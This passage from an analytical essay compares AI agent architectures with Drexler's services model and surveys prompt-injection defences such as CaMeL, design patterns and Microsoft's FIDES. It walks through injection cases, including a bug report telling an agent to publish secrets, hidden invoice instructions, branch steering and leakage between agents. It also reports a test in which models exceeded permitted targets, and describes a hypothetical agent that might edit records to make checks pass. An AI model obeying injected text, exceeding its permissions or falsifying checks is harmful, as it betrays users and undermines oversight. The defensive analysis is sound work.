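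These experiments show that the arrangement of agents matters, but they give less support to the stronger claim that better models alone will not solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues called that claim a conjecture, although *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a design for business systems, presents it as a finding. Cemri and colleagues also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind those of late 2026.

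The study has no single agents for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the failures came from using a team. A single agent can also repeat steps, misread a task or stop too soon. Two failures that clearly require a team, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, made up less than 3% of the total.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the other failures (repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets) depend on agents sharing a process, and do not arise when each agent has its own context. These three made up about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. But separate contexts lead to other failures, especially when agents work for different people and hold private information.

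### One agent or several at equal cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provided the missing comparison between single agents and teams given the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The paper's 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and design.

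They built four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work without contact and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The table gives the success rate of single agents and the relative change for two of the four team designs.

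| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

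Across all tasks and all four designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Decentralised teams had the best results on web searches, at +9.2%, and on business activities, at +5.6%.

The run records show what caused the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, so the team covered more material. In *Minecraft*, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages between the agents used up the budget.

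Kim and colleagues concluded that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the results for software repair, but decentralised teams still helped with business activities, where single agents had already reached 62.9%. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the exact figure suggests, because the effect behind it was only tentative once the researchers allowed for the similarity of results within each set of tasks.

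They also estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures come from analysing the text of the runs, and measure extra work caused by failures of coordination. Failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance by itself. An orchestrator that checks results may be useful, but the 17.2 and 4.4 figures don't measure how much it changes the chance of failure.

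These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same token budget, averaging only 4,800 tokens per trial, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. Anthropic's team of agents could use far more tokens than a single agent. A company that cares more about a better answer than its cost may still choose a team, even if a single agent would use tokens more efficiently.

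### What the agents divide

In Drexler's 2019 account, services differed in competence because developers optimised each one for its own task. The agent teams described here mostly lack this kind of specialisation. Anthropic's lead agent and subagents ran on different models, but Anthropic sold both as general-purpose. In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, the agents in a team differed only in scale and in the roles assigned in their prompts.

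Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams of mixed models on web searches. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained two points, largely because of the stronger model. This was a preliminary test of general models and does not show what specialists with different training could contribute.

The agents have different roles, as Drexler recommended in his 2023 open agency model. ChatDev has executives, and Anthropic's system has a lead agent, searchers and a citation agent. However, a prompt only describes a role and does not enforce it. ChatDev's product officer could end discussions it had no authority to end until Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow.

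The most important thing Anthropic's research system divides among its agents is context. Each subagent reads a lot of material and returns a short summary, so the team can use more text than fits in one model's context. Kim and colleagues' results on financial tasks suggest that dividing the work can help even without a larger budget. But the agents don't need different abilities or training for this benefit.

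Separate contexts give some protection against error, because a reviewer that has not read the writer's reasoning is less likely to accept a conclusion merely because the reasoning sounds convincing. Drexler had also suggested limiting what each component knows. In Anthropic's system, though, the lead agent writes the subagents' instructions and receives their findings, so it controls much of what they know. The division of labour can change with every question, and Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour.

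Adding roles does not guarantee useful criticism either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of models that estimated probabilities for a set of markets. In one case, agents that criticised one another's work abandoned a correct minority view. In another, a series of agents produced a confident estimate because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. These are individual cases, but they show that a system can have a critic or a final reviewer and still lack an independent check.

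### Where fixed workflows remain useful

Workflows still have advantages for routine business tasks. A firm that handles thousands of similar invoices knows most of the steps in advance. It can test each step separately, estimate the cost beforehand and put an ordinary software check between reading an invoice and paying it. Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks because workflows are predictable and consistent. They also suggested sending easy questions to smaller, cheaper models, which is easiest when a firm knows what kinds of requests to expect.

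Developers have continued to build on these patterns. *Building Effective Agents*, in the documentation for the Spring AI software framework, provides working code for them. The patterns therefore remain available to business developers, though the documentation doesn't report how many companies use them.

The arithmetic of repeated errors adds to the case for checks between steps. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

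0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

*The Six Sigma Agent* recommends breaking business tasks into small steps and using redundant agents that reach a consensus on each. Suppose three agents attempt every step and the majority answer wins. If their errors are independent, the chance that a step succeeds rises to

3(0.95)² − 2(0.95)³ ≈ 0.993,

and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to about 0.86. Three copies of one model may make the same mistake, however, in which case the vote adds cost without adding much reliability. A check in ordinary code, such as comparing an invoice with its purchase order, does not share the model's blind spots.

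A model-directed loop is more attractive when the exceptions are too varied to list. Investigating a disputed invoice might require searching old emails, reading a contract and asking the supplier for a delivery note, in an order that depends on what each step reveals. The firm can put a loop inside its workflow to investigate the dispute and recommend a resolution, while still allowing only fixed code to call the payment function.

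## 2025: systems built with enforced separation, and what it cost

In most of the agent teams described so far, a prompt assigns each model a role, but the model may not keep to it. Several designs from 2025 enforce the limits in ordinary software, so the limits hold regardless of what text the models produce. These designs come closest to Drexler's services, because he relied on controlling what passes between components. Their designers were addressing a more immediate problem, prompt injection.

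### Instructions hidden in data

Testers of ChatGPT's plugins found in 2023 that a model can treat outside text as instructions. An attacker can hide instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. A model with tools can then leak a file or send a payment by following those instructions.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker submits a report of a plausible fault. In a note at the end, the attacker claims that a maintainer has authorised access to the project's secrets, and tells the agent to read the file that holds them and post its contents as a public comment. A person would see the note as an odd footer to a bug report, but the model receives one continuous string of text in which nothing reliably separates the report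 from the instruction.

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same solution doesn't work inside a language model. Unlike a database language, ordinary language has no grammar that distinguishes commands from data, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

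Developers first tried to train models to ignore hidden instructions, or used classifiers to detect them. Narisetty and colleagues cite an experiment that tested twelve such defences. Earlier reports had shown almost no successful attacks against most of them, but attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. They also cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models resist attacks better, but an attacker can send thousands of emails and needs only one to work.

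### How CaMeL divides the work

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, one that has tools but never reads untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a working system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues including Shumailov, describes how CaMeL works.

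The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. It does this before any tool runs, so it has not read any tool output. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a second model, the quarantined model, which reads the text and returns an answer but cannot call tools. The program stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees the answer.

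An interpreter, software that runs a program step by step, connects the two. CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, and carries these tags over to any value computed from it. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments' tags against a security policy. For example, a policy might stop `send_email` from sending anything derived from private data to a person who isn't allowed to read that data.

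Because the program is fixed, text returned by a tool cannot add a call that the planning model didn't write. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. The policy limits what data may go into the calls the program contains. Both protections work even if neither model detects an attack.

The two models can also be copies of the same general model, as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. CaMeL's separation depends only on what each copy receives and can do, whereas the critics in Drexler's proposal needed different training to be independent of the planner.

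### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose the firm rebuilds its accounts assistant on CaMeL. The clerk should no longer paste invoices into the chat, because CaMeL trusts everything in the user's message and the planning model would read any instruction hidden in the pasted text. The clerk saves the invoice as a file instead, and asks the assistant to pay it if it matches its purchase order. The planning model might write a program like this:

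```python
text = read_file("invoice-2291.txt")
invoice = quarantined_model(
    "Find the supplier, invoice number, order number, "
    "amount and currency",
    text,
)
order = find_order(invoice.order_number)

if (invoice.supplier_id == order.supplier_id
        and invoice.amount == order.amount
        and invoice.currency == order.currency):
    pay_invoice(invoice.supplier_id, invoice.invoice_number,
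                invoice.amount, invoice.currency)
else:
    notify_clerk("This invoice does not match its order", invoice)
```

Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the invoice to email the firm's supplier list to an outside address. In a model-directed loop, the model would read the instruction and might produce the email call. Here only the quarantined model reads it. Even if that model follows the instruction, the program contains no call that could send the list.

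The hidden line might instead be an instruction to report the amount as €18,400. The quarantined model may well follow it, but the amount then doesn't match the order, and the program notifies the clerk. The attacker has still changed which branch the program takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. CaMeL allows this because both branches were in the original plan. It does little harm in this program, but if the clerk had asked the assistant to pay any invoice under €500 without checking the order, a dishonest supplier could have been paid €499 without supplying anything.

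The firm also has to write a policy for `pay_invoice`. The safest rule would refuse any argument that depends on an outside document, but it would block every payment, because the supplier, the number and the amount all come from the invoice, as does the order number that the program used to find the order. The firm could have the clerk confirm each payment. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this brings back a human judgement that attackers can target, and that people grow tired of approving requests. They consider the deepest open problem for such designs to be tasks in which untrusted data has to lead to an important action. A better policy would repeat the comparison with the purchase order in its own code, so that the check applies to every payment whatever program the model writes.

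CaMeL doesn't check whether the plan is good. If the planning model left out the comparison with the order, the interpreter would still run the program. If the model misunderstood the clerk, the program could pay the wrong invoice even with no attacker involved. A planning model with its own aims could write a program that served them, as long as each call satisfied the policy.

CaMeL is designed to protect a trusted planning model from outside attackers, whereas Soares's objection to Drexler concerned the model itself. CaMeL would make it easier to review plans, as the open agency model proposes, because the whole program is written before the first tool runs, but it does not require anyone to read the program.

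### What the design patterns forbid

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate untrusted data from the choice of actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) described six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depended on current language models. They advised building agents that cannot perform arbitrary tasks. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

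| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may choose only from a fixed list of actions, and may not see their results | Nothing, if it is in the results, because the model never reads them |
| Plan then execute | The model may not add or change actions after it has read outside data | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
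| Map-reduce | The models that read documents may not use tools, and may return only restricted answers such as yes or no | Change the answer about the document that contains it |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text, and the model that reads it may not use tools | Change what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute (used by CaMeL) | The model may not change its program after outside data arrives | Change values in the program and steer it between existing branches |
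| Context minimisation | The model that writes the reply may not see the user's original prompt | Influence the first action, such as a database search, if it is in the prompt |

The map-reduce pattern suits a firm that wants to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to its accountants. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could also get a file included by sending a real invoice. The malicious file cannot affect how the other models classify their files or where the email goes.

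A fixed list of tools is much weaker protection if the model fills in the tools' arguments later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Hidden text could still lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, an email assistant may send the right person the reply its user asked for, but with secrets encoded in invisible characters.

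The stricter patterns give up more of a language model's usefulness. An action selector that never receives any data is immune to instructions in the data, but its developers have to foresee every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend narrow systems for security rather than for efficiency, which was Drexler's reason, and accept that such systems will be less useful.

### The measured cost

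The standard test for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel applications, combined with attacks hidden in the results of tool calls. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which would nearly triple the bill for the model.

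The loss was larger when Peters-Gill and colleagues tried CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Stronger models generally handled CaMeL's constraints better, and the average reduction for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool, which takes some work but only once.

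In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a more serious limit. They argued that AgentDojo overstates how well systems with fixed plans perform, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A typical task is to pay a bill saved in a named file, and both steps are obvious from the request. They built 60 tasks that all require replanning. For example, a shop's checkout page may ask the agent to log in first, or a website may email it a passcode. The table shows their results with GPT-4o.

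| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added limits | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | A program fixed in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | A list of tools fixed in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Tool permissions that it updates during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | An initial plan, with a validator that works during the task | 30.0% | 0.8% |

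CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. This result follows almost directly from the choice of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often real work needs a new plan. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed one way around a blocked step. The result still shows a clear limit on CaMeL, which a firm could use to pay routine invoices but not to investigate a disputed one.

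These tests are stronger evidence about lost tasks than about security. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They warned that stronger attacks might still work, because other researchers had successfully attacked every leading model they tested. Narisetty and colleagues similarly criticise most tests of enforced defences for using a fixed set of attacks instead of attackers who study the defence and adapt to it.

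CaMeL's protection against added tool calls comes from its design, so it depends less on such tests. Its protection of private data has known gaps. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly. In one, an attacker triggers an error that stops the program only if a secret value meets some condition, so anyone who can see whether the program stopped learns something about the secret. CaMeL is also not designed to prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, which could lead users to take the harmful action themselves.

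### When protected agents work together

Drexler's proposal depends on joining many services, so it matters whether a system of protected agents is itself protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it may not be. They built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL without any extra data policy. A lead agent took the user's request, a second could search a database, and a third could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

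The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the lead agent included the summary, which contained the hidden instruction, in its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction as trusted text and wrote a program with two calls, one to Slack and one that sent the details to the attacker.

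The same failure can occur in almost any team of this kind. If an agent can read untrusted data and include it in a written request to another agent, the second agent's plan can depend on that data. An agent at the bottom of the hierarchy is exposed too, because the agent above it can put the result of one request into the next.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. The instructions go to the receiving agent's planning model, while data from tools travels separately as variables that this model cannot read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one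 point for the two strongest models.

The variables keep their tags when they pass between agents, so one policy can apply to the whole team. This supports Drexler's case for control through interfaces, but the interfaces have to preserve the source of every piece of data. Most agent teams exchange plain-language messages, which don't preserve it.

### Partial versions in products

Microsoft has put a more flexible form of separation into Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature, called FIDES, is based on *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues. FIDES lets the model choose each step, as in an ordinary loop. Software labels the data the model reads, marking it as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before each tool call.

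In the bug-report example, the agent may be fooled into opening the file of secrets. The file's contents are labeled private, so the software treats everything the agent produces afterward as private. When the agent tries to post a public comment, the software blocks the call or asks a person to decide. Developers can also hide untrusted text from the main model and send it to a quarantined model without tools, which is the default setting.

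Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers Alex's email. One message, from Priya, contains sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both messages may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, he would be in both sets and the agent could send the reply.

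Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. If they forget to label a tool, the software treats its data as trusted and public, the least safe assumption. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the software normally treats the rest of the run as untrusted, so an agent may lose access to tools it needs. GitHub's MCP server can supply similar labels, and GitHub's command-line coding agent can enforce them for some tools if the user turns on an experimental setting.

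Google cites CaMeL as a partial inspiration for Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks whether each action the browser agent proposes fits the user's goal. Google Cloud explains that the critic receives only a description of the action and can veto it. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the model that chooses Chrome's actions still reads web pages, and the critic's judgement can be wrong. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) reports that the agent can read only certain sites and can pass data only to sites on a second list. The browser itself helps enforce these limits.

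These products limit where data can go but let the model change its plan. The coding agents in Weber's survey can also change their plans, so CaMeL's fixed program remains the exception.

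## Early 2026: the claim that the services model came true, and where control sits

By the start of 2026, companies were selling both fixed workflows and loops in which a model chose its own steps. That January, Drexler published *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), which looks back over twenty-seven articles he had written in two years. He claimed that in that time compound systems, made of many components, had become dominant, that orchestration of those components had become central, and that "agentic" workflows organised behaviour around tasks and did not pursue goals of their own. He wrote that his framework had "anticipated this direction".

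The third claim matters most for safety. Drexler reasons that evolution produced every intelligence people have known and favoured creatures that preserved themselves, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. A model can therefore reason about goals, or work towards one when a task calls for it, without a long-term goal that organises everything it does. As in 2019, he accepts Bostrom's reasoning about systems with unbounded goals but denies that a very capable system needs such a goal.

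### The evidence in the footnote

Drexler supports the claim about compound systems in a footnote. The footnote cites two of his own articles and one other source, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a February 2024 post by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues on Berkeley's AI research blog.

Zaharia and colleagues define a compound AI system as one that uses several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, search systems or other tools. Their examples mostly date from 2023. Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then filtered and scored them. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested constructions, with a conventional program that deduced what followed from them. Google's Gemini scored 83.7% on a broad multiple-choice exam when the prompt included a few worked examples, and 90.04% when software sampled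 32 answers to each question and used the most common one if enough of them agreed.

The post also gives two figures for businesses, from colleagues at Databricks, which sells software for building such systems. They found that 60% of applications using language models had some form of retrieval-augmented generation, and 30% used chains of several steps. Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant passages into the prompt. In its basic form, as Weber explains, the model plays no part in the search and only writes an answer from the passages. The 60% could therefore include chatbots with a document search attached. Chains of several steps are closer to what Drexler means by orchestration, but only a minority of the applications used them.

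The post's date is also a problem, because Drexler was describing changes over the two years to January 2026 and the post appeared near the start of that period. Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain the best way to get good results, but that isn't evidence of what happened later.

Zaharia and colleagues' definition of a compound system is also too broad to support his third claim. It covers any model with a tool, including ChatGPT Plus, in which the model decides when to call each tool, and the open-ended loops that were furthest from Drexler's idea of a service. Their post lists AutoGPT and BabyAGI among the frameworks developers were using. They asked whether ordinary code or a model should drive a system's control logic, and left the question open.

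One of their reasons for building compound systems does match his. They thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that a neural network will avoid certain behaviours, and argued that developers can control it more tightly by filtering its output. Their other reasons were performance, access to current or private information, and cost. In one hypothetical example, tripling a model's training budget raises its success rate on coding problems from 30% to 35%, while generating many answers with the existing model and testing them might raise it to 80%.

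Such advantages may not last. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that innovations in compound systems can be early signs of what the leading models will later be able to do. If techniques tend to move from the surrounding system into the model, the number of compound systems in one year is a poor guide to how AI will be structured a few years later. Training models to use tools has already moved some decisions into the model.

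Weber provides better evidence about orchestration. Among published case studies of multi-agent systems on one developer platform, the most common designs in 2025 had a central model that either sent each request to a suitable worker or divided a task among several workers. These case studies cover only deployments that someone chose to publish, but they support Drexler's second claim.

Weber also found that when vendors changed their labels from "copilot" to "agent", the products changed too. A copilot typically takes one step in a program such as a spreadsheet, and the user keeps, corrects or undoes the result. An agent plans and carries out many steps, and the user sees only the outcome. GitHub said that it had named its coding product Copilot, not autopilot, and that developers should review generated code before running it. It has since added an agent mode. Orchestration has become common,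 but a model often does it.

### How others read the claim

In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark endorsed much of Drexler's essay. He credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than an inscrutable independent agent. He particularly liked Drexler's advice to build institutions through which people can direct AI.

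The same issue opens with Clark's account of his own agents, which read thousands of research papers and wrote reports while he went hiking. In under an hour, Anthropic's Claude Cowork collected his newsletter archive and built a search system for it, which he had been trying to get Claude to do for years. He planned to add "lieutenant" agents to hand out work while he slept, and expected to be surrounded by agents "working increasingly of their own free will".

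Clark's account is deliberately literary, so that phrase is weak evidence of how the software works. But the arrangement he describes is quite different from Drexler's, because Clark chooses the topic and general models do nearly everything else, including planning the work. His endorsement supports the idea that powerful AI has arrived as something people can put to work, but it doesn't show that the work has the structure Drexler recommended.

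*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by an admirer who has followed his writing for more than a decade, is more critical. It warns that the work is abstract and leaves out important questions, such as when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agent systems, and what happens if only a few companies can afford to build the largest models. It also asks when people should still worry about misaligned AI, given Drexler's argument that a good structure reduces the need to trust each component.

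According to a footnote in that essay, Drexler wants readers to see what AI systems people could build, so that they can choose better. He is not straightforwardly predicting how people will build them or prescribing how they should. This is probably the fairest reading of his recent work, but a framework that describes several options gains little support as a forecast when the industry takes one of them. Drexler writes that the work "is not an exercise in prediction" in the same essay where he credits it with anticipating events.

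Online replies were divided. A reader who had joined the 2019 debate complained that Drexler had ignored the missing questions even when people asked him them directly. Another recalled a review of forecasts made in 1995, in which Drexler came last of seven futurists after predicting nanotechnological assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026. Someone answered that he had foreseen a worldwide hypertext system in 1986 and now rarely predicts when a technology will arrive. His record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it matters less for a claim about the structure of existing products, which people can check.

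Some readers also found *Framework for a Hypercapable World* too vague to assess. Drexler disclosed that Claude had summarised the earlier articles and that he had steered the revisions and edited the result.

### Three things "came true" could mean

Someone who says that events vindicated Drexler may mean that his forecast was right, that developers built the structure he described, or that this structure made AI safer.

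Drexler's 2019 forecast that AI would develop as a set of services has some support, although he conceded in 2023 that general models were doing the work he had expected of specialised systems. In January 2026, nobody could yet say whether services would reach superintelligent performance before anyone built a general agent.

Evidence supports a forecast only if rival forecasts made that evidence less likely. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Drexler's view and Gwern's, which was that tools would turn into agents because agents are more useful. On Drexler's view, products with many components might be 90% likely. On Gwern's they might be 80% likely, since an agent also needs tools and software around it. Seeing such products would then raise the probability of Drexler's view from 50% to

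0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The figures are invented, but they show why the spread of compound systems is only weak evidence for one view over the other. Evidence about what chooses the steps in those systems would be much stronger.

Drexler again recommends the division of roles from his 2023 open agency model, and compares it to the institutions that put spacecraft on the Moon. He presents this as a way to use AI and names no company that works this way. Anthropic's research product has orchestration, but its lead model writes the plan, and people don't choose among alternative plans as they do in Drexler's model.

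To show that the structure made AI safer, someone would have to compare the same model inside and outside it and measure the harm. The tests of CaMeL did this for prompt injection, but Drexler's essay includes no such comparison. He argues from design that a structure can produce trustworthy results even if some components are unreliable. He also lists remaining risks, including deceptive AI, human misuse and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what people intended.

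A later test shows a gap in the claim about task-focused behaviour. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none. These are OpenAI's own figures from its launch of Astra and need independent confirmation, but they suggest that an agent can work on its assigned task, as Drexler says, and still exceed the task's bounds. They also suggest that staying within those bounds depends partly on the model, not only on the structure around it.

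### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) describes systems by where control sits, which avoids much of the argument over the words "service" and "agent". The name comes from Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who divided a person into mind and body. In an AI agent, the cut separates the learned model, which produces text, from the scaffold, which turns the text into actions. The paper uses the term only for this software boundary and makes no claim about minds.

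Control here covers setting goals, granting permissions, storing memories, checking results, recovering from errors and stopping. It is exogenous when ordinary code or people outside the learned model perform these functions, and endogenous when the model performs them through its training and internal state. An agent usually has some of each. For example, a scaffold may enforce a limit of 50 tool calls, while the model's output determines whether the agent stops after ten.

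The paper contrasts this arrangement with the brain, where prediction developed as part of controlling a body. Circuits in the spine and brainstem keep a person upright through fast reflexes, and newer circuits adjust these older ones without replacing them. Signals about the body's state are always available to the circuits that select actions. A language model, however, first learns to predict text, and engineers add the means of control afterwards. If the scaffold tracks the remaining budget, the model can account for it only when the scaffold writes it into the prompt. The paper calls this narrow channel a symbol bottleneck.

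The separation has advantages. A model trained on human writing starts with knowledge of how people solved problems and corrected their mistakes, which would take a long time to learn by trial and error. Developers can also put logs and permission gates at the boundary.

The same boundary causes trouble because small changes to a prompt, a tool's schema or the format of stored memories can alter what an agent does, even if the task stays the same. The paper calls this wrapper sensitivity. It makes testing harder, because a poor scaffold can hide a model's abilities until a minor fix reveals them.

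The paper distinguishes three types of system, which it treats as regions of a continuous range.

Bounded services leave the authority to act with people and institutions. The paper's examples are Drexler's comprehensive AI services and Scientist AI, a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and states how uncertain it is. Such systems can plan, forecast and check other systems' work without acting on their own for long periods. They can still do harm if their advice is persuasive but wrong, or if people get used to approving whatever they recommend. This category is narrower than Drexler's concept, which allowed agents with bounded tasks.

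Cartesian agents divide control between the learned model and the scaffold. The paper's standard example is the loop that ReAct made popular, which most commercial agents now resemble. Developers can add abilities quickly by adding tools, and they can inspect or restrict the agent at many points. The drawbacks are that the agent is sensitive to changes in the scaffold and that errors can compound over a long task.

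Integrated agents learn more of the control functions, including when to look for information, backtrack or hand over a task. The paper's examples include MuZero, which learned to predict what mattered for its decisions in games, and robots whose networks turn images and instructions directly into movements. These agents may cope better with disturbances in settings that give constant feedback. But they need expensive data from interaction with the world, and people have fewer places outside the model to block or examine a decision.

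The paper predicts that control will gradually shift from the scaffold to the model unless people deliberately resist it, as reinforcement learning turns more of the scaffold's rules into behaviour the model has learned. The software boundary between them can stay the same. The model still produces a JSON tool call and the scaffold still runs it, but the scaffold determines less of what happens. Companies may also sell a model and its scaffold as one product, which hides the boundary from customers.

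The paper offers an argument and a forecast, with no experiments of its own. It says that developers would have less reason to move control into the model if Cartesian agents became reliable on long tasks regardless of scaffold details. The argument matters for Drexler's claim because a system can keep all of its components while control moves from one to another.

### One invoice in three systems

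For example, suppose the accounts assistant is handling invoice 2291 from the paper supplier. The €1,840 total matches the firm's order, but the delivery note lists fewer boxes than ordered.

In a bounded service, the firm's code sends the model the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note, and asks for any discrepancies and a recommendation. The model, which has no payment tool, returns one answer and the service ends. The clerk reads the recommendation, may call the supplier, and makes any payment through the bank's website.

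In a tool-calling loop, the clerk writes "clear this month's supplier invoices", and the model can call tools that find orders, search the firm's email, send the clerk a question or pay a registered supplier. At invoice 2291, the model's output determines whether the next step is to look for an explanation, request payment in full or move on to the next invoice. The scaffold holds the bank credentials, requires the clerk's approval for payments of €500 or more, and ends the run after 50 calls.

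A command-line agent receives the same request, but it has a shell on a computer in the accounts department, where a payment program is already logged in. It might write a script that reads every invoice in a folder, compares each with its order and delivery note, and submits a batch of payments. If the script rejects invoice 2291, the agent could search the email archive, loosen the script's matching rule, or edit the delivery record to make the numbers agree. None of these steps needs its own tool. The agent can do whatever its computer account allows, within any limits the firm has set on the shell or at the bank.

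| Decision | Bounded service | Tool-calling loop | Command-line agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The firm, in code written beforehand | The clerk, in a sentence that the model has to interpret | The clerk, in the same sentence |
| Who splits it into parts? | The firm's programmers | The model | The model, which may also write scripts or start subagents |
| Who picks the next step? | The code, and then the clerk | The model, from a short list of tools | The model, from almost anything the shell can run |
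| Who holds the authority to pay? | The clerk | The scaffold below €500, and the clerk from €500 upwards | The agent, through its computer account, up to the firm's and the bank's limits |
| Who decides to stop? | The code, after one answer | The model, or the scaffold after 50 calls | The model, unless the firm has added a limit on time or cost |

A developer could change almost any of these entries. For instance, the firm could make the bank refuse every payment from the command-line agent until the clerk confirms it.

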